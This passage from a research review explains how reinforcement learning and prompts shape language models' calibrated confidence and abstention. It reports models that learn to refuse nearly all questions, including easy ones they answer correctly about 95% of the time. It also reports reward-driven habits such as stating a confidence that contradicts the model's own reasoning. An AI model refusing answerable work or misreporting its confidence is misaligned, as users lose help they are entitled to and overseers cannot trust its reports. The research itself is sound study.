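This reward isn't strictly proper. If both weights are 0.2 and the answer has an even chance of being right, the model does best by stating a confidence of about 48%, not 50%, because lowering r reduces the penalty for a wrong answer and q must then be lowered too. RLCR's rule is better by the standards of the previous section.

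RL-ARC nevertheless gave better results than RLCR. Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on six unfamiliar datasets. RL-ARC had an ECE of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR and 0.50 for RLVR. Its accuracy was 47.3%, compared with 46.0% for RLCR and 47.6% for RLVR. With Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC had an ECE of 0.17 and RLCR had 0.22.

The slight push towards lower confidence can't be the whole reason. Lee and Lee also tried each extra penalty separately, and either one leaves the best value of q exactly at the true probability, as in RLCR. Yet the ECE was 0.15 with only the penalty on wrong answers and 0.21 with only the penalty on right answers. So rewards that favour the same honest report can lead to noticeably different behaviour, presumably because they update the model differently during training.

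The improvement is also narrower than the ECE suggests. On unfamiliar questions, Qwen2.5-7B trained with either RLCR or RL-ARC gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one only about 54% of the time. RL-ARC had mostly lowered the model's confidence without making it much better at picking out its mistakes. Its Brier score of 0.26 was slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%, though RL-ARC did better with Qwen3-8B, at 0.23.

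### Training on real forecasts

The closest parallel to a human forecaster is a model that predicts real events and receives its reward when the outcome is known. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model questions about future events, asked for one probability, and used the negative Brier score as the reward. Because the question fixes the event, the model can't get a good score by choosing an answer it knows is false and giving it a probability near zero.

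*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this kind of training improves the Brier score by 5–10%. Xu et al. (2026) report in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that one 14-billion-parameter model matched the accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated.

*Advancing Event Forecasting* warns that long training can also push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. A strictly proper rule shouldn't encourage this, but GRPO can cause it by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, 80% and 95%. The Brier score favours 80% on average, because 95% gains a little if the event happens and loses much more if it doesn't. After the division, whichever forecast scores better gets +1 and the other gets −1, however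 large the difference between them. The 95% forecast therefore gets +1 70% of the time and −1 30% of the time, an average of +0.4, so the algorithm moves the model towards 95%. Tan and colleagues removed the division for this reason, citing work by Bereket and Leskovec.

More recent systems look for their own evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 settled questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The model could search the web, but a filter was meant to hide anything published after each question's cutoff date. On 265 test questions it had a Brier score of 0.254, narrowly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger Anthropic model, at about 5% of the running cost. A lead of 0.002 on so few questions could easily be luck, since the example in the previous section needed about 1,340 questions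 to confirm a lead of 0.0025. Both scores are close to the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would earn, though the test included questions on which bettors were undecided.

Xu et al. point out another weakness of settled questions. The outcomes may already appear in the model's pretraining text, so a correct forecast may come partly from memory. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by asking about events that haven't happened yet and rewarding the model once the outcomes are known. Its developers trained an agent for eight consecutive days, saved a version each day and tested all of them on the same 500 questions. They report that the training improved its predictions. This method meets the consequence test quite directly, since a wrong forecast helps to shape a later version of the model.

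### What the results leave unexplained

These experiments change the reward but keep the starting model and the questions the same, so they are good evidence that rewards can move a model's behaviour towards the report that scores best. They can't show why the model reports a particular confidence, because the reward depends only on the answer and the stated confidence. The model might weigh the evidence for each answer, or it might have learned that answers to questions with a missing paragraph are usually wrong and report low confidence whenever a paragraph is missing.

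Some of the models' mistakes suggest that habit plays a part. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers with a confidence for each. This worked well for medical diagnosis, where the expected calibration error (ECE) of the first answer was 0.01, against 0.16 without a calibration reward. But on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1. Fewer than 30% of its sets contained the right answer, so accurate confidences would usually have added up to much less. The ECE of the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model that gave only one answer. The reward penalised this habit throughout training, but the model didn't try enough alternatives to lose it.

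In several of Tan and colleagues' runs, Qwen2.5-3B kept stating a confidence of about 10 out of 100 for hundreds of training steps while its accuracy improved. Asked which company produced an episode of the television series *The Grand Tour*, it answered correctly, wrote that the answer came directly from one of the sources, and stated a confidence of 10. Tan and colleagues think the model had misread the scale as running from 0 to 10, and that training reinforced the mistake because low confidence earned a higher expected reward. The problem mostly disappeared when they repeated the runs. They recommend checking that the model's written analysis supports its stated confidence, because the reward did not depend on whether the two agreed.

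## Experiments that penalise wrong answers

The experiments so far rewarded models for stating their confidence accurately. A simpler reward, called *ternary*, ignores stated confidence and gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. To maximise its expected reward, a model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Of all the methods in use, this one most directly penalises confident mistakes, though the model can always avoid the penalty by saying "I don't know".

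### TruthRL: one point off for an error

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) set λ at 1, which puts the threshold for answering at 50%. They used GRPO to train two openly available models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on CRAG, a set of factual questions. In one version of the test, each question came with retrieved documents that might contain the answer.

With the documents, Llama's wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. It abstained on the remaining 24%. When the reward treated abstention as an error, the same model got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong, and almost never abstained. Distinguishing abstentions from errors therefore lowered right answers by about 4 points and wrong answers by about 20. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time, while some models trained only for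 accuracy answered nearly all of them wrongly.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. A reward of +0.5 gives the same confidence threshold for answering as an error penalty of 3, and a reward of −0.5 gives the same threshold as a penalty of 1/3. The model abstained on 34% of questions in the first case and 15% in the second, a difference in the direction the theory predicts.

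Some of this caution carried over to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama got 83% of them right before training. After TruthRL it got 85% right and abstained on only 3%. Wei and colleagues compared this with R-Tuning, which trains a model to imitate the reply "I don't know" on questions it can't answer. The R-Tuning model abstained on 91% of the maths problems, apparently because it had learned to produce the phrase without learning when to use it.

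### Raising the penalty

A penalty of 1 is mild, since many human mistakes do far more harm than a right answer does good. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a separate model for each of several penalties, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Their main experiment used logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver has to work out who is which from the statements of five to seven people. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 of these puzzles.

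With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 cut wrong answers to under 2% during training, though in a later test the model trained with a penalty of 1 neither solved nor declined about 3% of puzzles. The models trained with penalties abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. They never saw the labels "easy" and "hard", so they had learned to respond to something in the puzzles or in their own attempts.

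About 80 steps into training, the λ=10 model was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 this had fallen to 10%, while it still abstained on more than 95% of the hard ones. The λ=20 model also stopped answering, but it never started again.

When Mohamadi and colleagues graded the λ=10 model with a penalty of 20, it averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, whereas a model that always abstains scores 0. So a model of the same size could earn a good score under the harsher rule, but training under that rule did not produce one that did.

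They repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Penalty for an error | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% |

The first point of penalty reduced the share of wrong answers by about 5 percentage points and the share of right answers by less than 1. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduced wrong answers by another 2.5 percentage points and right answers by 19. Even so, when a wrong answer is penalised 10 points, the λ=10 model still scores higher, averaging about 0.35 points per problem compared with about 0.30 for the λ=5 model.

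Between 10% and 21% of the MATH answers marked wrong, depending on the penalty, differed from the reference answer only in notation, such as the typesetting command for a fraction, so some correct answers were penalised.

On medical exam questions, Qwen3-1.7B had much less knowledge to draw on, and without a penalty it got only half of them right. The λ=5 model answered 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right. The λ=10 model abstained on 99.6%. Its near-total abstention is easier to justify than the λ=20 model's, because the threshold for answering at λ=10 is 91%, and none of the medical models reached that accuracy even on the questions they answered.

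### How a model stops answering

Other groups have seen models stop answering under much smaller incentives. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical questions with four rewards for abstaining, equivalent to error penalties of about 0.3, 0.6, 1 and 1.9. Granite-3.3-2B abstained on 0%, 7%, 78% and 100% of the questions, so nearly all of the change came between penalties of 0.6 and 1.9. Qwen-3-4B, which could answer more of the questions correctly to begin with, went from 0% to only 41%. The test sets had about 100 questions, but the difference between the models is far too large to be chance.

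The most extreme case comes from search agents, models that look things up over several steps before they answer. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for a refusal. A model should then answer whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right. An agent trained without the refusal reward answered 49% of the questions correctly, but one trained with it refused 99.9% of them and got none right.

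This can start because of how GRPO calculates advantages. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the result the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times, giving six wrong answers and saying "I don't know" twice. With λ=1, the rewards average −0.75, with a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, so the algorithm makes abstention more likely. Early in training, a model gets many questions wrong, and Gao and colleagues found that groups of attempts with only errors and abstentions outnumbered the other groups that affect how often a model abstains.

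Training a model to say "I don't know" to hard questions can also make it say so to easy ones, because the same parameters produce all its answers. Once the model abstains in all eight attempts at a question, every attempt earns the same reward, so it can't learn from comparing them. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with a ternary reward and 64 questions per step, it soon abstained on everything and stopped learning. With larger batches, it didn't abstain on everything, but its accuracy still fell early in training.

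Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, give a mathematical account of why a model stays silent. Let a be the probability that the model answers, and let m be its average score when it does. Abstaining scores 0, so the expected score is am. Training doesn't change a directly. It changes an underlying number v, with a = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), and the effect of a small change in v on the expected score is

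a(1 − a)m

The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 at a = 0.5, about 0.01 at a = 0.01, and about 0.00002 at a = 0.00002. So when the model almost never answers a question, training barely pushes it towards answering, even if answering would now earn a good score.

Developers often add an *anchor* to training, a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. This should pull a silent model back towards answering. But Che and colleagues show that the pull of the usual anchor, a KL penalty, contains the same factor a(1 − a) as the reward's push, so both fade as the model stops answering.

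Suppose half of the training questions are easy and the model gets 95% of them right, but only 10% of the others. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the average reward for answering is 0.8 on easy questions and −2.6 on hard ones, or −0.9 overall. A model that first learns one general tendency to answer or abstain will learn to abstain. Its average reward then rises from −0.9 towards 0, so the training curve looks like steady improvement. The best policy would answer only the easy questions, for an average reward of 0.4 across all questions.

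Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. The model began each reply by choosing between a word for answering and a word for refusing, which let them measure the exact probability that it would answer. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, and was 0.00002 or less by step 8,000. Yet when they forced the model to answer those questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time. All three runs gave the same result.

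They then repeated the runs without the rewards from the hard questions and left the rest of the training unchanged. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000. The penalties for errors on hard questions had therefore stopped the model from answering easy ones.

A larger model, with seven billion parameters, also stopped answering within ten steps. It began to answer again about 6,000 steps later, although this was a single run. A developer who stopped the training after a few thousand steps would have had a model that answered almost nothing.

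This account may also explain why the λ=10 model recovered on the logic puzzles. At its most cautious, it still answered 3% of the easy ones. If that chance was the same for every easy puzzle, about one in five groups of eight attempts still contained an answer that the algorithm could compare with the abstentions. By contrast, a model whose probability of answering is 0.00002 answers about once in 50,000 attempts.

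It also suggests why TruthRL avoided collapse. Che and colleagues argue that collapse happens only if answering every question would lose points on average, and that TruthRL's training questions may not have met this condition. With retrieved documents, Llama was right slightly more often than wrong before training. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the same model had no documents and started out wrong on 55% of the questions and right on 39%.

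GRPO can also cancel the effect of making the penalty larger. Suppose one of eight attempts is an answer and the other seven are abstentions. A right answer gets an advantage of +√7, about 2.65, and a wrong one gets −√7 whether the penalty is 1 or 20, because a larger penalty increases the standard deviation in the same proportion. Once answers are this rare, GRPO therefore reinforces answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A developer who chose λ=9 to require 90% confidence could get a model that learns to answer at 60%.

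### Proposed repairs

One possible remedy is to discard the groups in which every attempt got the same reward and sample new questions in their place. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't change how much the model learns per attempt. It learns more from each training step, but each step needs correspondingly more attempts. Other remedies change the reward for abstaining.

Gao and colleagues make the reward depend on the other attempts in the group. If any attempt is right, they treat the question as one the model can answer, and an abstention earns −1. If none is right, an abstention earns +1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use plain right-or-wrong rewards, so that groups in that half with only errors and abstentions don't push the model towards abstaining. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward. On new questions from the general-knowledge collection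 used in training, Llama then got 43% right, abstained on 41% and got 17% wrong. With the ordinary ternary reward, it got 35% right, abstained on 54% and got 12% wrong.

This repair makes the model more useful, but it also lowers how confident the model must be for answering to be the better choice. Suppose the other seven attempts in a group of eight all give answers. Even if each attempt has only a modest chance of being right, at least one of the seven will probably succeed, and an abstention would then earn −1. Answering has the higher expected reward once each attempt's chance of being right is above about 20%, compared with 50% under the ordinary reward with λ=1.

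*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a gentler adjustment. It computes the usual GRPO advantages, then raises the advantage for abstaining if most of the answers in the group were wrong, or lowers it if most were right. This beat TruthRL's reward on 17 of 31 test sets, a small gain. The method needs at least one non-abstaining answer in the group, so it can't correct a model that already abstains every time.

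For search agents, Zhang and colleagues set the reward for refusing separately for each question. They first measure how often the model gets the question right, and give a smaller reward for refusing questions it can usually answer. A "courage" setting lowers the reward further, because refusing takes far less work than searching. They also cut the reward whenever the model refuses more often than expected. An agent that first imitated examples of good searches and was then trained with this reward got 53% of questions right and refused 19%, and 66% of the answers it gave were correct. When trained without any reward for refusing, it got 55% of questions right, but only 56% of the answers it gave were correct.

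The opposite problem is a model that stops abstaining altogether. This happened when Gao and colleagues used only right-or-wrong rewards in the first stage. The second stage couldn't bring abstention back, because there were no abstentions left to reward. Jha and colleagues had the same problem with open-ended maths questions. Granite's answer was "I don't know" for only 0.03% of them before training, and for none afterwards.

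### Is it safer to score stated confidence?

Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence in each answer, and the developer rewards it for being correct and for reporting its confidence accurately. After training, the developer hides answers whose confidence is below a threshold. This method is close to that of Damani and colleagues but puts more weight on correctness.

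The main argument is that the Brier score corrects large errors most strongly, so it would still raise a reported confidence that had fallen to 0%. On the mixture of questions that had led the small model to stop answering, the share of easy questions it would answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The seven-billion-parameter model reached 98% on the first measure and 94% on the second. However, Che and colleagues trained a simple formula to read confidence from the model's internal activity, so the result may not hold for confidence that the model writes out.

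Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on MATH. They trained one model with a reward like that of Damani and colleagues and kept only the answers whose written confidence was above the threshold for each penalty. At λ=1, the approaches were nearly equal. At λ=10, the model trained with the penalty gave many more right answers than the confidence model (63% against 43%) and about as many wrong ones (2.8% against 2.6%).

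The confidence model had trouble stating its confidence precisely. Raising the threshold from 67% to 83% changed almost nothing, so the model rarely stated a confidence in that range. Raising it from 83% to 91% removed nearly half of the right answers. At a threshold of 91%, the model has to distinguish an 85% chance of being right from a 95% chance, and the Brier score penalises such small errors only weakly.

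Scoring confidence therefore seems less likely to make a model stop answering, because the model keeps answering throughout training. It isn't more accurate when errors carry a very large penalty. The comparison on MATH also doesn't show which method is safer overall, since none of its penalty-trained models collapsed.

### Prudence or avoidance?

A model penalised for wrong answers may give fewer of them because it declines questions it is likely to get wrong, or because it avoids answering whatever its chances of being right. The questions it declines are better evidence of which pattern it has learned than the drop in wrong answers. Similarly, after a patient dies, one surgeon may turn down operations that are likely to fail, while another stops operating altogether. Both make fewer fatal mistakes, but only the first is being prudent, because the second avoids operations regardless of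 their chances of success.

Mohamadi and colleagues looked at the 154 MATH problems on which the λ=1 model usually abstained. The model trained without a penalty got 34% of its attempts at these right, compared with 88% overall. Abstaining on them looks prudent, since the expected score for answering is negative. The λ=10 model usually abstained on 878 problems, and the model trained without a penalty got 75% of its attempts at those right. That average is still below the 91% threshold, but it could include many problems that the model would almost always solve.

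This happens on individual logic puzzles. The model trained without a penalty solved one puzzle on every attempt, while the λ=10 model abstained on 72% of its attempts and solved it on the rest. In one of those abstentions, it followed the same reasoning as a successful attempt, stopped just before the solution and wrote that the puzzle was getting complicated. Among 44 abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, 59% cited time or effort, and the wording was similar whether or not a less heavily penalised model could often solve the puzzle.

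Abstaining can still be a sound judgement about one attempt, even if the question is solvable. When Mohamadi and colleagues kept asking the λ=1 model the same puzzle until it answered, up to 64 times, its right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. About four in five of the new answers were right. The model may not have found the solution on its first attempt.

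The silent model in the experiment by Che and colleagues is much harder to call prudent. It refused questions that it would have answered correctly about 95% of the time because of errors on other questions. It behaved like the surgeon who gives up operating, though it may not have felt anything similar.

A model can also learn to say "I don't know" without losing knowledge. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for any reply that didn't contradict retrieved documents, so abstaining received the same reward as a right answer. Wrong short answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. When instructed to make its best guess, the model was about as accurate as before training. So the abstentions didn't come from lost knowledge, and an instruction could reverse them. This fits prudence better than a fixed habit of abstaining, although it doesn't show that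 the model declined the right questions.

The most direct test is to make a model answer the questions it declined and compare its accuracy on each one with the threshold. If the model declined out of prudence, its accuracy on those questions should be low. Another experiment would separate difficulty from its usual signs, for example by writing easy puzzles in the long, nested sentences typical of hard ones. A prudent model should still answer them, while a model that has learned to avoid a certain kind of text should decline. Researchers could also measure whether a heavier penalty makes a model check its work more before giving up, as a careful person would. And they could tell the same trained model that errors now carry no penalty, or a large one, and see whether it changes which questions it answers.

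## Do models act on the stakes they are told about?

The scale test measures whether a system takes more care when an error would have worse consequences. Training under one fixed penalty can't show this, because every error is penalized equally. Researchers therefore keep the model fixed and change the *stated stakes*, the consequences of an error as described in the prompt (the text a user or developer gives the model).

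Most of these tests state an error penalty λ and use the scoring from the previous section. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth giving at a penalty of 1 but not at a penalty of 25, so a model that tries to maximise its score should decline more questions as the penalty rises. It might also check its work more thoroughly, which should raise its accuracy.

The penalties are fictional, since nobody takes anything away from the model after a wrong answer. A model that ignores them may be insensitive to stakes, or it may give little weight to a number in a prompt. But some prompts also ask the model to maximise its score, and a model that ignores the penalty then fails at the task itself.

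### Penalties announced in the prompt

Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 existing models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, before training any of their own. They used school maths problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They told each model that it could reply "I don't know" and that an error carried a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, then asked for the answer with the highest expected reward. In a control version, they left out the penalty.

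On the medical questions, no model abstained at any penalty, although 6% to 36% of answers were wrong. At a penalty of 25, a model with only 6% wrong answers would average −0.56 points, so it would have done better by abstaining on every question. Models also almost never abstained on the school maths problems.

The science questions gave a different result. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them with no penalty and 20.8% at a penalty of 100, while DeepSeek-V3 went from 1.6% to 10.9%. These increases are small, given that a penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only at about 99% confidence, but they are evidence against Mohamadi and colleagues' conclusion that prompts can't override what training has instilled.

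Some models' written reasoning shows that they noticed the penalty. Under a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 called a question about two people's salaries ambiguous, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, and then answered 99,076.92. Mohamadi and colleagues count this as an error, but it is exactly the total if both salaries rose by 40%, so the model's decision to answer may have been better than its score suggests. Under a penalty of 25, DeepSeek-R1 went back over a simple sum about kittens, noted the risk of losing 25 points, and declined to answer.

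Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, ran a similar test called RiskEval on ten models, with penalties of up to 100, and also asked each model to state its confidence. The questions came from GSM8K, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions written by experts. On all three, stated confidence and abstention rates changed little as the penalty rose, and the models kept answering almost every question.

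A larger penalty doesn't make an answer any less likely to be right, so the models' confidence should stay steady. But they should abstain more often as the penalty grows, and they didn't. Wang and colleagues tried adding an instruction to abstain if the stated confidence was too low, which made almost no difference either.

### Confidence that the models don't use

Wang and colleagues then used the optimal rule, instead of the models' own decisions, to choose which answers to keep. They kept an answer only if the model's stated confidence was at least λ/(1+λ). The table gives some of the results on HLE for penalties of 10 and above. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, which puts different penalties on a common scale. A model that always abstains scores 0.

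| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score with the optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule helped every model, but they all still scored below 0, for different reasons. GPT-5-nano answered despite reporting serious doubt. Its confidence averaged 51% when the penalty required at least 91% to justify answering, and its decisions agreed with the rule only 19% of the time. Qwen3-Next's decisions agreed with the rule 49% of the time, and much of its trouble was overconfidence, which a rule for using the confidence can't correct.

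So GPT-5-nano had useful information about its own reliability, and a single line of code could use that information to make a far better decision than the model did. A person with a stake normally hesitates without prompting when she is unsure and sees what a mistake would do. These models don't seem to connect their uncertainty to the consequences of a mistake in this way. When a developer adds the rule, the system as a whole responds to the penalty, but the response comes from the developer's code, and the model's reported confidence stays the same.

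Wang and colleagues also point out that stated confidence may be a poor guide to what the model's decision depends on, so a model could be acting consistently on an internal estimate that it doesn't report. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, avoided this problem by supplying the estimate. He gave small open models, with three to eight billion parameters, a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct, and a threshold for answering, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037.

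Larger models may be able to make the comparison but do so only when prompted. Moon cites an experiment by Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues in which leading models chose better when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

### When a higher threshold does change behaviour

Kalai and colleagues found models that were more responsive to stated stakes. They put 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each question came with either an instruction always to guess or a scoring rule that gave 50%, 75% or 90% credit for abstaining, equivalent to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the credit for abstaining rose.

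Stating the rule also improved the models' scores. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 per question when the prompt didn't mention the rule and 0.18 when it did, and Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models adjusted much too little at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four scored below 0 and would have done better by never answering.

With no scoring rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of the questions unanswered. When told that only correct answers earned credit and that it should make its best guess, it left 1.5% unanswered. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

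The difficulty of the questions partly explains why these models were so responsive when those in the other two experiments barely responded. Mohamadi and colleagues saw abstention rise only on their hardest set, where the models had more reason for doubt. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found no response on HLE, which is harder still.

The kind of question may matter more. SimpleQA tests isolated facts, which a model either recalls or doesn't. HLE and GPQA often require a chain of reasoning, which ends in a definite answer even when the reasoning is unsound. The models also differed, since most of those that Mohamadi and colleagues tested are a generation older than the four that Kalai and colleagues used.

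The wording of the prompts also differed. Mohamadi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues gave only the points, so a model had to work out that a penalty of 9 calls for 90% confidence. Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold and told the model to abstain below it, so their prompt was partly a description of penalties and partly an order. The prompt in RiskEval also asked for the model's "best answer", which may have discouraged it from declining. The choice between describing a penalty for errors and a reward for abstaining seems to matter less, since Kalai and colleagues got similar results with penalties in a small additional test.

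Moon's experiment shows that models can abstain more often without responding to the threshold they are given. He used the same rule as Kalai and colleagues on 12 versions of small open models. Adding one line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. The rule requires more abstention at higher thresholds, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

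Some models also declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one. A model following a consistent policy could not do this unless its confidence in the answer changed, yet one model did it on 40% of the questions. These models responded to the option to decline but not to the stakes.

| Test | Models | What the prompt gave | Effect of a higher penalty or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
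| Mohamadi and colleagues | 11 leading models, mostly from 2024–25 | Points only | Almost none, except on GPQA |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 models of various sizes | Points only | Almost none |
| Kalai and colleagues | 4 leading models from 2025 | Points and a threshold | More abstention, but too little |
| Moon | 12 versions of small open models | Points and a threshold | None, or slightly less abstention |

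Whether models act on the stakes they are told about seems to depend on both the model and the wording of the prompt. Only large recent models showed a clear and general response, and only when the prompt spelled out the threshold.

### Payoffs, norms, tips and threats

If models respond to more than the size of a penalty, other kinds of wording might work better. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined three kinds in a single prompt: a request for the model's confidence, announced payoffs, and five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence was above 70%.

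After each abstention, the researchers made the model guess, to see which questions it would have got wrong. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure facts, GPT-5 mini declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right, so it was fairly good at choosing which questions to decline. The researchers also removed parts of the prompt, which showed what each part contributed.

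| Prompt for GPT-5 mini | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 56% | 36% |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% |
| Without stated confidence | 25% | 26% |

The payoffs made the model more cautious, but it didn't treat them as a score to maximise. When Zong and colleagues multiplied each payoff by 100 in turn, GPT-5 mini responded far more strongly to the larger reward for abstaining than to the larger penalty for errors. Yet a penalty of 100 raises the break-even confidence to 99.4%, so a model maximising its score would have abstained on nearly every question. Moon suggests that whether the prompt rewards abstention at all matters much more than the size of the reward. This would fit his finding that abstention hardly changed when the reward for it rose from 50% to 90% credit.

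The principles had an effect even though they mention no penalty. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B, adding them did more than any other step to direct abstentions toward questions the model would have got wrong. A conscientious person might respond to a reminder about honesty in the same way. But the result complicates the case for a stake, because if a list of virtues makes a model as careful as a penalty does, the penalty may work mainly as a hint that the user wants caution.

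GPT-5-mini left 63% of SimpleQA questions unanswered when given no scoring rule, but only 3% of PopQA questions when Zong and colleagues simply asked for an answer. No change of penalty in any of these experiments changed its rate of unanswered questions by as much as this 60-point difference between settings.

Users have also tried to give models a more personal stake by offering tips or making threats. In *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025), Meincke and colleagues offered models money or threatened them before asking difficult multiple-choice questions. The offers and threats had no significant effect on overall accuracy, although they improved results on some questions and worsened them on others. The test gives no sign that the models worked harder when a prompt raised the stakes, but it doesn't show whether a threatened model would decline more questions.

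### Training a model to follow a stated target

Telling an ordinary model about a penalty is a hard test, because its training probably never linked such announcements to real consequences. A developer can create that link by stating a different penalty in each training prompt and then applying it. The same model might then learn to be bold or cautious depending on the penalty stated.

Early attempts to train models to act on stated stakes had little success. Wu and colleagues, whose work on combining quizzes with different penalties is discussed above, gave a confidence target p in each prompt and set the penalty for an error at p/(1−p), so that answering raised the expected score only when the chance of being right was above p. The trained model made about the same number of errors at every target. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning many thresholds at once.

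He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more specific cause in GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of a larger penalty. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and gets six right and two wrong. Each wrong answer loses 0.11 points at a target of 0.1 and 9 points at a target of 0.9.

| Target | Reward for a wrong answer | Advantage after GRPO's division (right / wrong) | Advantage without the division (right / wrong) |
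|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.11 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +0.28 / −0.83 |
| 0.9 | −9 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +2.5 / −7.5 |

With the division, the algorithm treats the two cases identically, although one penalty is 81 times as large as the other. The same happens in every group with only two kinds of outcome. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve information about the size of the penalty. These groups were rare in experiments by He and colleagues, and became rarer during training. Doubling the number of attempts per question, from 8 to 16, didn't solve the problem.

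The model in the earlier experiment could read the target in its prompt, but the target rarely mattered during training. That the model did not respond to the stakes is therefore reasonable evidence about the algorithm, but only weak evidence about what a model can learn.

He and colleagues' method, RLEC, leaves out the division. That causes a new difficulty, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1, and the few questions with very high targets then dominate the training. Their remedy is to multiply all the rewards for a given target by (1 − p)ᵇ. For an answer with probability q of being right, the expected reward becomes

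(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹(q − p)

This is positive exactly when q is greater than p, whatever the value of b, so the best policy stays the same. But b changes how much questions with high targets influence the model. A wrong answer at a target of 0.9 loses 9 points when b = 0 and only 0.9 points when b = 1.

When trained with b = 0, the model learned to distinguish the targets fairly early, but its abstention rate swung sharply. With b = 1, training was steady, but the model barely distinguished the targets. He and colleagues therefore raised b gradually from 0 to 1.

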